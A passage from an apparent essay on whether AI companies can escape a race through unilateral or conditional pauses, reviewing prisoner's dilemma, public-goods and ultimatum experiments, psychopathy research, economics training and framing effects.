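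Vitalik Buterin objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is effectively the same as the more openly nationalistic plans to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up so that the bad guys won't get there first. Two groups that both think this way are in the same position as two unselfish companies that each trust only their own precautions.

Alexander's estimates show how much the choice to race can depend on a developer's confidence in itself. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent but thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90 per cent chance of working. With the textbook payoffs and a catastrophe valued at −10, a 25 per cent risk makes the game a stag hunt, while a 10 per cent risk leaves it a prisoner's dilemma. A company that believed its own leadership would cut the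 risk to 10 per cent would therefore want to race even if all its rivals offered to stop. Alexander himself would not, and in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more advanced models and moves its staff to alignment research and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

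This might be attractive under the textbook payoffs. Suppose both companies are racing and each round carries a 20 per cent risk, so that each gets −1.2. If one pauses for a round while the other keeps going, the one that pauses gets −2, which is 0.8 less than it would get by racing. If the other then joins it for just one round, it gets 3, which is 4.2 more than it would get by racing. The pause is worth trying if the chance that the rival will follow is more than about 19 per cent, and the threshold is lower if the joint pause would last longer. This calculation leaves out any lasting damage from falling behind. Pausing would be a far worse gamble near the end of a race, when one lost round might decide the outcome.

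A company could apparently avoid the gamble by promising to pause only if everyone else does. Protesters demanded this of AI companies in March 2026, and Alexander called it reasonable, though unlikely to succeed, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*. Irving disputes that such a promise is strictly easier to obtain than an unconditional pause, even though a company gives up nothing if the others refuse. To keep the promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals have really paused, and the evidence will be ambiguous and partly a matter of game theory. He says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A company can more easily decide to stop its own training runs, because it can define the pause to suit how its teams already work.

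If every company promises to pause once all the others have, they all keep their promises even if none of them pauses. For a pause to begin, one company has to go first, or they all have to agree on a date and on what counts as a pause.

Irving's plan still leaves some ambiguous evidence, because the company that pauses must later judge whether its rivals have followed. A rival might stop its largest training runs but continue smaller experiments, or say that it had been planning a break anyway. The company would face strong pressure to interpret such signs in a way that let it resume. It could reduce that pressure by announcing in advance when it will resume and exactly what its rivals must do to keep it paused.

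## Experiments with ordinary people

A company that pauses first is betting that its rivals would rather follow than take advantage. Researchers have tested people on small versions of that bet since Flood and Dresher's experiment at RAND in January 1950.

### A hundred rounds in 1950

The players were Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and John Williams of RAND. They could communicate only through their moves. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in cents. Alchian's come first:

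| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Defecting paid each man more, whatever the other did. If both had defected in all 100 rounds, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. Both cooperated in 60 rounds, and both defected in only 14.

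Joint cooperation paid Williams twice as much as Alchian, and the two men fell out over this. They wrote comments between rounds, which William Poundstone recounted in a 1992 book, according to Truth on the Market's *armen alchian plays prisoners dilemma* (2008). The blog post *fairness vs goodness* quotes some of them. Williams saw almost at once that both could gain by cooperating. Alchian took longer to see this, and still defected now and then because he thought a fair result would give both men about the same total. "He's crazy," Williams wrote. "I'll teach him the hard way." Alchian complained, "He won't share."

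Alchian had a point, because if he had defected in every fifth round while Williams went on cooperating, each would have finished with 60 cents. Williams would have borne the cost, and their joint earnings would have dropped from $1.50 to $1.20. A reader of the blog post compared Alchian to a worker striking for higher pay. Williams punished him instead of cooperating, and they ended with $1.05 between them. Two countries that both prefer a slowdown to a race could quarrel in the same way over who keeps the lead.

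Flood and Dresher thought the result counted against Nash's equilibrium. Nash replied that they had not tested it, because a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. In theory, both players should still defect in every round. In the last round, there are no later rounds to consider, so both should defect. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the start. But Nash thought nobody could reason reliably through a hundred such steps. He expected people to play roughly as if the game had no fixed end, cooperating under the threat of retaliation, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

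Nash was struck by how little Alchian and Williams had earned. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote, meaning that they should have cooperated more. He suggested that a proper test would rotate the opponents and hide the moves until the end. Flood and Dresher kept to their own interpretation.

Other evidence mostly favours Nash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments at about the same time, and neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" players followed the backward argument. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had students play a series of ten-round games against changing opponents. The students typically cooperated until shortly before the end of a game and then defected. With experience, they began defecting earlier. Agreements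 in Abraham and colleagues' model of the AI race can unravel in a similar way as AGI approaches.

### The secretaries

Adam Curtis's television series *The Trap* (2007) popularised another RAND experiment. In its version, RAND's analysts tried their games on their secretaries, expecting them to betray one another. The secretaries cooperated every time, and the analysts decided they were unfit subjects.

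Flood's memorandum of June 1952 describes a game in which two secretaries divided money. Under the solution that theory proposed, the first secretary would keep a sum *m*, and the two would share only an additional amount *g*. If *m* were a dollar and *g* 50 cents (the figures are invented), an equal split of *g* would leave the first with $1.25 and the second with 25 cents. The secretaries instead divided everything equally. When Flood inquired, he learned that they had come with a "prior agreement to share all proceeds equally".

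The secretaries had changed the game before it began, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether people betray each other when they have made no agreement. But it does illustrate a complaint by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. In a passage reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2014), she objects to models that treat people as trapped in a dilemma. Investigators keep prisoners apart on purpose, whereas people who share a resource can talk and can sometimes change the rules. Theory alone can't establish whether they can do so in a given case.

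Early experimenters found it hard to stop players' sense of fairness from affecting the results. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the usual theory. In a 1954 report on another small experiment, Nash and three colleagues advised using lopsided games, so that players would have no obviously fair division to agree on. Roth takes this to mean that the players' sense of fairness could outweigh the money on offer. Alchian and Williams had played a lopsided game, however, and they argued about the imbalance.

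### How often people cooperate

By 1960, experiments with the prisoner's dilemma had produced contradictory results. In another RAND paper, *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) attributed this to technique, and ultimately to the different interests of economists and psychologists.

Cooperation rates vary widely with the design of the experiment. David Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 37 studies published between 1958 and 1992 and found an average cooperation rate of 47 per cent. Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had people play many games for money, each with a new partner. They cooperated 9 per cent of the time when a game lasted a single round, 27 per cent when each round had a 50 per cent chance of leading to another, and 38 per cent when that chance was 75 per cent.

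Dal Bó's players behaved much as the theory of selfish players predicts, at least in direction. Experienced players mostly defect against strangers they will never meet again, and they cooperate more when they might meet again. The 9 per cent cooperation rate among strangers who won't meet again is discouraging for anyone who expects goodwill alone to stop a race.

An average also hides differences between people. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) tried to measure these in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, using a public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each of four players has 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four. Contributing a token therefore costs its owner 0.6 but leaves the group as a whole 0.6 better off. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 32. If one player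 keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24 each.

The 44 participants had to write down how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, so they did not have to guess what the others would do. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others' average contribution rose to a certain point, and less as it rose further.

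The game works like a stag hunt for conditional cooperators who match one another closely, but it is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma for free riders. The mixture matters because if 30 per cent of people are free riders, about three-quarters of randomly formed groups of four will contain at least one.

One free rider can lead the rest of a group to contribute less. Suppose three conditional cooperators each start by giving 10 tokens and afterwards match the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round, while the fourth member gives nothing. Their contributions fall from 10 to 6.7, then to 4.4 and then to 3.0, although none of the three has become more selfish. Real groups commonly start by contributing around half of what they have and give less over repeated rounds. Fischbacher and colleagues noted that even conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the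 others, which would make contributions fall faster.

Punishment can stop the decline in contributions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. In groups whose members stayed together, most players contributed nothing in the last round if they could not punish, and more than four in five contributed everything if they could. Purely selfish players would not have paid to punish anyone in that last round. But in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found that players in some cities also punished people who had contributed more than they had, and that punishment increased cooperation much less there.

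Some of this apparent kindness may be confusion. James Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, estimated that about half of those who cooperated didn't understand that keeping their tokens would earn them more. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) told people that the other players were computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, and many still behaved like conditional cooperators. This suggests that the figure of one half overstates how many people care about fairness. It casts less doubt on the prediction that people will copy what others do, because that prediction can hold even if they copy out of confusion.

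### Fifteen small-scale societies

Most of these players were students in rich countries. To find out whether other people behave the same way, researchers have often used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

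People rarely play the game that way. According to *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance*, a textbook chapter, the most common offers are between 40 and 50 per cent of the total, and responders refuse offers below about 20 per cent roughly half the time.

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of hunters, herders and farmers for *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Behaviour departed from the selfish model in all of them, but in different ways. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused a low offer. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers were higher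 in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family. An individual's sex, age or wealth explained little of the variation in offers.

This fits poorly with the view that either strategic competition or cooperation is human nature. People's behaviour seems to depend on what they are used to doing together.

The refusals are less reassuring than the offers, because they show that people who aren't selfish may still not be safe rivals. Someone who turns down 20 per cent would rather both players got nothing than see the other get four times as much. Armstrong and colleagues excluded this preference from their race model by assuming that no team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Ordinary people can have this preference because they object to unfairness, at least when the disaster is the loss of a few dollars.

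### An AI race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han designed an experiment based on the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues, and published the results in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing one rival for "technological supremacy".

In each round, the two players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned units each round: 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further at the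 end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had been unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10 per cent for some pairs, 60 per cent for others and 90 per cent for the rest. These are the expected earnings, in units, of players who make the same choice throughout a race of average length:

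| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, always choosing Unsafe was ruinous, and players who had to commit to one choice for the whole race would be in a stag hunt. But players could switch from round to round, which made a single unsafe choice very tempting. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would beat a rival who was always safe, and even at the 90 per cent setting would face only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That player would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

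Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time from the second round on. The researchers also found no sign that people who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task made more unsafe choices.

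The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing these results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which is significantly more often in a simple comparison but not in regressions that account for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups played at different times and weren't well matched, since 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

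The findings Fernández Domingos and Han emphasise come from exploratory analyses, which they ran after the registered hypotheses failed. The clearest is that people responded to their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

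The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is barely statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern seems to reverse, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, neither the rival's last move nor the player's position in the race is significant at the 5 per cent level, although both come close.

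They warn that none of these associations proves that one move caused the next. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe paid more in every round, so people might have chosen it nearly as often if they had been racing alone against a clock.

The most important difference from AI is that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. There was no shared catastrophe of the kind that makes restraint rational in the models of Fudenberg and Koh or of Katzke and Futerman. An experiment in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would be closer to the AI race and might produce quite different behaviour. Researchers have since repeated the race with AI models in place of people.

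Still, the players' response to rivals fits earlier experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han compare it to the tit-for-tat rules that many people follow in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their rival played Safe, which gives a little support to Irving's plan for a unilateral pause. But participants saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, and AI companies have no comparable view of their rivals.

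### Small stakes and anonymous strangers

One objection to these results is that people who are generous with small sums may be ruthless with large ones. Economists took this seriously as early as 1942, when Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman argued, as Roth recounts, that answers to hypothetical questions are worthless because people cannot know how they would react. Experimenters came to pay players according to what they did, but usually not very much.

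Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied cooperation for larger sums in *Split or Steal?* (2012), using a British television show. Each episode ended with something close to a prisoner's dilemma, for stakes that averaged more than $20,000, and 53 per cent of contestants cooperated. Evidently, stakes of thousands of dollars don't make everyone purely self-interested. But the contestants had talked to each other first, and some may have cooperated to look decent on television. The researchers also found little sign that contestants cooperated more when they had reason to expect their opponent to cooperate, which is evidence against treating conditional cooperation as universal.

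Stakes seem to matter more for refusing unfair offers. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues offered villagers in north-east India sums that ranged from small change to many months' earnings. As the sums grew, refusals of low offers almost disappeared. If governments behaved similarly, a country behind in the AI race might accept a more lopsided agreement than the small-stakes experiments imply. But no experimenter can offer a stake like national survival, so extrapolating that far would be rash.

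Anonymity probably biases the results towards defection. In Sally's pooled studies, letting people talk beforehand raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points, even though their promises were not binding. The leaders of AI companies know one another, and many of their staff have worked for more than one of these companies, so they have far more opportunity to talk than two strangers on Prolific. They may also have old grudges. Sally's figure is an average over groups of people with no shared history, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular rival will keep a promise.

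Laboratory games are better at showing how a change in the rules affects behavior than at predicting how often people will cooperate. An experimenter can add punishment or hide the other player's moves while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a real arms race. The games also refute the claim that people always exploit a cooperator when they would benefit. They don't establish what percentage of AI developers would do so, because the heads of AI companies are not a random sample of the population. Even the students in these experiments differed, and economics students have a reputation for defecting more than others.

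## Psychopathy, economics training and the effect of the frame

In *The Trap*, Adam Curtis claims that economists and psychopaths are the only two groups that have behaved in experiments exactly as game theory predicts. Whether he is right depends on what the theory predicts. Selfish players should defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but they can rationally cooperate in a repeated one. Someone who takes every short-term gain and ends up poorer for it is selfish, but doesn't behave like the rational player in the models.

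### Homo economicus in the Tokyo suburbs

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues looked for that player in *In Search of Homo economicus* (2014), which has the same title as Henrich's study of small-scale societies. They recruited 446 adults from fairly wealthy suburbs of Tokyo to play anonymous one-off games with strangers. In one, the dictator game, one player divided a sum of money and the other player had to take whatever was left. In the other, a prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep some money or give it to their partner, who received double the amount.

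To qualify as *Homo economicus*, a participant had to keep everything every time. Thirty-one people (7 per cent) did. Another 39 came close, giving away no more than 15 per cent as dictators and cooperating at most once (Dolan, 2014, *Scientists go looking for an actual 'Homo economicus'*).

The two groups made similar choices for different reasons. The 31 were intelligent, deliberate and less impulsive than even the most consistent cooperators, while the 39 were selfish on impulse. Only the 31 look much like game theory's rational actor.

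Curtis's "only" therefore seems wrong. The 31 were suburban residents with manipulative personalities, but Dolan reports that they showed no other signs of psychopathy. Curtis is closer to the truth about everyone else, since 93 per cent of the sample gave something away at least once when they had nothing to gain.

These groups are small, but they could affect whether other people cooperate. The inequality-averse player in the earlier example would cooperate only if she was at least 87.5 per cent sure that her partner would too. If the 31 were the only people who would defect on her, she could cooperate. If the 39 were included as well, the share of likely defectors would rise to 16 per cent and she would defect.

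### Psychopaths in the prisoner's dilemma

Psychologists usually divide psychopathy into two parts. The first is coldness, manipulation and lack of remorse, and the second is impulsive and antisocial behaviour. In *The Homo Economicus as a Prototype of a Psychopath?*, Fuchs and Lingnau (2024) argue that *Homo economicus* has the first part without the second, like the "corporate psychopath" of business research. This fits the 31 people in Tokyo quite well. But Fuchs and Lingnau compare definitions and have no sample of their own, so their article provides no evidence about how real psychopaths play.

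*Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008) compared 24 male criminal psychopaths from high-security psychiatric hospitals with 24 men from the general population. The men played a repeated game against a computer, and the psychopaths defected more often and earned more. Noll, Endrass and colleagues report in *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths* that they replicated the finding with professional bank traders.

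The higher earnings were due in large part to the opponent's strategy. The computer played "tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never punishes a player who defects every other round. With the textbook payoffs, that player alternates between 5 and 3 points, averaging 4 per round, while steady cooperation earns only 3. A rational, selfish player who understood the program would have exploited it too.

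Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, used a less forgiving program, which answered a defection with a defection two times out of three. With the textbook payoffs, constant defection against this program earns about 2.3 a round and steady cooperation earns 3. The 30 players, half of them women, came from a university and were not chosen for having a diagnosis. They filled in two psychopathy questionnaires and played 40 rounds while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

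Across the whole group, psychopathy had no significant correlation with cooperation. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Among the 15 men, the correlation was −0.58 on one questionnaire but slightly positive on the other. With so few men, even the stronger figure is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to −0.84. Men who scored high on the first questionnaire were also more likely to break off mutual cooperation. The program then defected in return, and these men ended up cooperating with a defecting partner more often than other men did. This departs from the rational model, in which a selfish player would protect a profitable partnership.

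Rilling and colleagues suggested, based on the brain scans, that people low in psychopathy lean towards cooperating and need mental effort to defect, while the reverse is true of people high in psychopathy. However, the high scorers reported much the same emotions about the game as everyone else, and inferring effort from activity in a brain region is risky.

The opponent in both studies was a machine, but Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) had people play each other in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*. They gave a questionnaire to 448 male students, picked 60 from the top and bottom quarters, and had them play 40 rounds in pairs for small sums. The high scorers' odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of the low scorers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 2.47, so the study can't show a difference in either direction.

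The two groups did seem to differ in how often they retaliated. After a partner defected, high scorers defected 78 per cent of the time and low scorers 68 per cent, but the two groups were about equally likely to defect without provocation. Balbuena and colleagues think that the high scorers' readiness to punish may deter cheating. However, they tested the difference as if every round were independent. Rounds played by the same person aren't, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

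After statistical adjustments, high scorers earned about half a point more per round than low scorers, but about a point less when they played other high scorers. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Harris quoted a rule from evolutionary biology that selfish individuals beat altruistic ones, but altruistic groups beat selfish groups. The experiment gives some support to the first half of the rule but not the second. Pairs of low scorers defected about as often as pairs of high scorers, and over the whole experiment the two types earned almost the same.

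Larger samples also show weak effects. Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of −0.15 between psychopathic traits and cooperation among 192 online players in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both follow a bell curve, someone in the more psychopathic half of the population has about a 45 per cent chance of being in the more cooperative half, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. In *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?*, an experiment with 314 players, Testori, Kempf and colleagues found that disinhibited people were worse at sustaining cooperation but cooperated about as much overall as other players.

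Researchers don't agree on which psychopathic traits predict selfish or uncooperative choices. In *Bargaining with the devil* (Berg, Lilienfeld and Waldman, 2013), 210 students played four economic games with imaginary partners. Coldheartedness and self-centred impulsivity were associated with selfish choices, while "fearless dominance", a mixture of boldness, charm and calm, mostly wasn't. Testori and colleagues, however, found that fearless dominance was the only trait that consistently predicted less cooperation.

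Some psychopaths may also be poor at predicting a partner's moves, which a rational actor must do to choose the best reply. Berg and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Cathy Widom in which the cold, unanxious type of psychopath predicted a partner's next move as well as the control group did. The impulsive type predicted less well, and was worse at foreseeing that a partner would defect right after the psychopath had defected.

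Studies of the ultimatum game have produced conflicting results. One study that Berg and colleagues review found that people high in psychopathy accepted lopsided offers more often than others did, as the theory of selfish players predicts. Another found that psychopaths with low anxiety accepted them less often. If the second result is right, these psychopaths were further from pure self-interest than the comparison group.

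Some psychopaths seem more strategic than this. Live Science's *Why It Pays to Be a Bit of a Psychopath* describes an experiment in which students chatted in small groups for ten minutes and then played a prisoner's dilemma. Students with mild psychopathic tendencies appeared to choose whom to betray, whereas full psychopaths are thought to break social norms regardless of the situation.

Personality predicts only a little about who will cooperate. Isabel Thielmann, Giuliana Spadaro and Daniel Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, pooled 770 studies of behaviour in six economic games, and the average correlations for different traits ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. How people like to divide money between themselves and others predicts cooperation better than most traits do. Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman found a correlation of about 0.3 in *Social Value Orientation and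 Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009). Measuring this preference in effect measures the concern for others that Binmore would add to the payoffs.

### Do psychopaths rise to the top?

Even if psychopaths play only slightly differently from other people, they might still matter a great deal by being in charge. The hosts of the Center for Humane Technology podcast say that people who dislike cold competition burn out or do something else, while those who don't mind it stay and get promoted. The world then looks as if psychopaths run it, although they are a small minority of the population.

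*Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), a well-known study by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, lends this some support. It assessed 203 managers and executives whom their companies had picked for development programmes. Eight of them, or about 4 per cent, reached a common research threshold for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1 per cent of the general population. But people picked for these programmes may not be typical of managers, and eight cases are too few to support a precise figure.

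Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* They found a weak positive correlation (about 0.07) between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Leaders with stronger psychopathic tendencies tended to be slightly less effective.

A correlation of 0.07 implies very little selection. If psychopathy and success in reaching the top both follow a bell curve, about 1.6 per cent of the most successful 1 per cent of people would be in the top 1 per cent for psychopathy. Among the most successful one in 100,000, about 2.2 per cent would be. The process Harris describes may be real, but on these numbers nearly all leaders would still lack extreme psychopathic traits.

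A correlation measured at one time also can't show whether callous people gain power or power makes people more callous. Cameron Anderson, Daron Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with Disagreeable Personalities (Selfish, Combative, and Manipulative) Do Not Have an Advantage in Pursuing Power at Work*. They measured students' personalities before the students started their careers, then measured their power at work about 14 years later. The selfish and combative ones had gained no more power than the others. Intimidating people helped them, but being less generous and getting along worse with colleagues held them back by about as much.

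The Tokyo study is better evidence for Harris, because the 31 consistent egoists were socially and economically successful. Yamagishi and colleagues called *Homo economicus* "the prototypical member of the social and economic elite", as Dolan reports. Psychopathy questionnaires may miss the selection of selfish people because they also measure impulsiveness, which damages careers. But the Tokyo evidence comes from just 31 people from wealthy suburbs, and it can't show whether selfishness helped them succeed or success made it easier to be selfish.

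The average rate of psychopathy among leaders also understates the chance that a small group of them includes at least one psychopath. If 4 per cent of potential leaders were psychopaths and five AI companies drew their heads at random from this pool, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the five was a psychopath. In some of the race models, one reckless developer is enough to make the others hurry. A developer can be reckless without a psychopath in charge, and a board or a government can restrain a developer that has one. An average from other industries also can't show whether anyone who runs an AI company now is a psychopath.

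### Does economics make people selfish?

The other group Curtis names is economists. Amadae said on the podcast that it is practically a crime to teach the prisoner's dilemma to Finnish students, because it changes the basis on which they trust each other. If she is right, teaching the model could make it true, because people would learn to follow it.

The evidence goes back to Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames (1981), who asked in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* whether people would pay towards a public good. In most of their experiments, players contributed between 40 and 60 per cent of their money, but first-semester graduate students in economics contributed about 20 per cent. When Marwell and Ames asked what a fair contribution would be, more than a third of the economics students refused to answer or gave replies that the researchers couldn't classify. The comparison was rough,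 because many of the other players were still at high school.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) found a similar gap in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* Students met in groups of three, talked, and then played a prisoner's dilemma for money, in private, with each of the other two. Economics students defected about 60 per cent of the time and other students 39 per cent. When the students could promise one another to cooperate, the economics students defected less and the gap nearly disappeared, even though nobody could enforce the promises.

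Neither result shows that economics courses caused the behaviour, because selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Frank and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by questioning students at the start and end of a term. They asked, for instance, whether the students would return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers became more cynical in a microeconomics class whose teacher specialised in game theory and industrial organisation than in one whose teacher worked on economic development, or in an astronomy class. But the students had chosen their own classes, and their answers were hypothetical.

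For *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left envelopes of cash in university classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56 per cent of theirs, and students in other classes returned 31 per cent. The sample was small, but the result suggests that economics students may act less selfishly in real life than they do in games or say they would.

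Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) had far more data for *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* Each semester the University of Zurich asks its students whether they will contribute to two funds for students in need. Business students gave less than others even before their first lecture, and the difference didn't grow as they studied, which points to selection. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011), in *Selection or Indoctrination*, also found selection among economics majors in Washington State, but students from other departments gave less after taking an economics course. Daniele Girardi, Sai Madhurika Mamunuru and colleagues (2021), in *Does Economics Make You Selfish?*, tested students before and after a microeconomics course and found little change in their generosity.

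Selection probably explains more of the gap than teaching does. If so, taking the prisoner's dilemma off the syllabus wouldn't do much to change how companies behave.

*The games economists play* (2017) examines whether economics students care less about fairness, have a different idea of what is fair, or expect less of other people. The experiment favoured the last explanation. The students mentioned fairness about as often as others and meant much the same by it, but they expected lower offers and so made lower ones. They behaved like hunters who would join a stag hunt but doubt that others will, and such hunters can change their behaviour once they have good evidence about the others.

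The model could also shape behaviour without anyone studying it, if managers and officials design rules for selfish people. Fuchs and Lingnau see traces of *Homo economicus* in competitive workplaces and financial incentive schemes. The classic demonstration is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel. Six began charging parents a small fine for collecting children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents who had felt they were imposing on the staff seemed to conclude that they were buying extra time.

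A small penalty for breaking an AI safety rule might have the same effect on a company that had been following the rule out of a sense of duty. A large penalty probably wouldn't, because even a company with no sense of duty would then be better off complying.

### The name of the game

The simplest way to test whether a description of a game can be self-fulfilling is to change only the description. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, calling it the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. The rules and payoffs were identical. About a third of the students cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two-thirds in the Community Game.

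The researchers chose the players by asking staff in the student residences to nominate students who seemed especially likely to cooperate or to defect. The nominations predicted almost nothing, because both groups cooperated at about the same rate when the game had the same name. Liberman and colleagues found the same pattern among Israeli trainee pilots nominated by their flight instructors. If the situation can outweigh reputation this much, knowing whether an AI executive is ruthless may tell us less about what he will do than Harris supposes.

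A game's name might affect cooperation by making people kinder, or by changing what they expect from each other. Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues (2012) distinguished these explanations in *Social Framing Effects*, using a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". People again cooperated more in the Community Game. But the difference vanished when the second player could see what the first had done before moving, and when only one player had a choice. If the word "community" had made people kinder, they should have been kinder in these versions too, so the name seems to have changed what players expected of their partners.

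A frame could change the outcome of a stag hunt by changing what players expect of each other. In the stag hunt in the first section, a player should cooperate if the chance that the other will cooperate is above one half. Players who expect the cooperation rate seen in the Community Game, about two-thirds, therefore cooperate, while those who expect the Wall Street rate, about one-third, defect. Both groups then see their expectations confirmed, and neither has any reason to think that the game's name caused the result.

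The name can't have this effect on a player for whom defecting is really dominant. It should also matter less as players learn more about each other. Students in a laboratory had almost nothing to go on but the name, while a government has intelligence reports, trade figures and years of dealings with its rival. These may still leave much doubt about the rival's intentions.

### Calling AI a race

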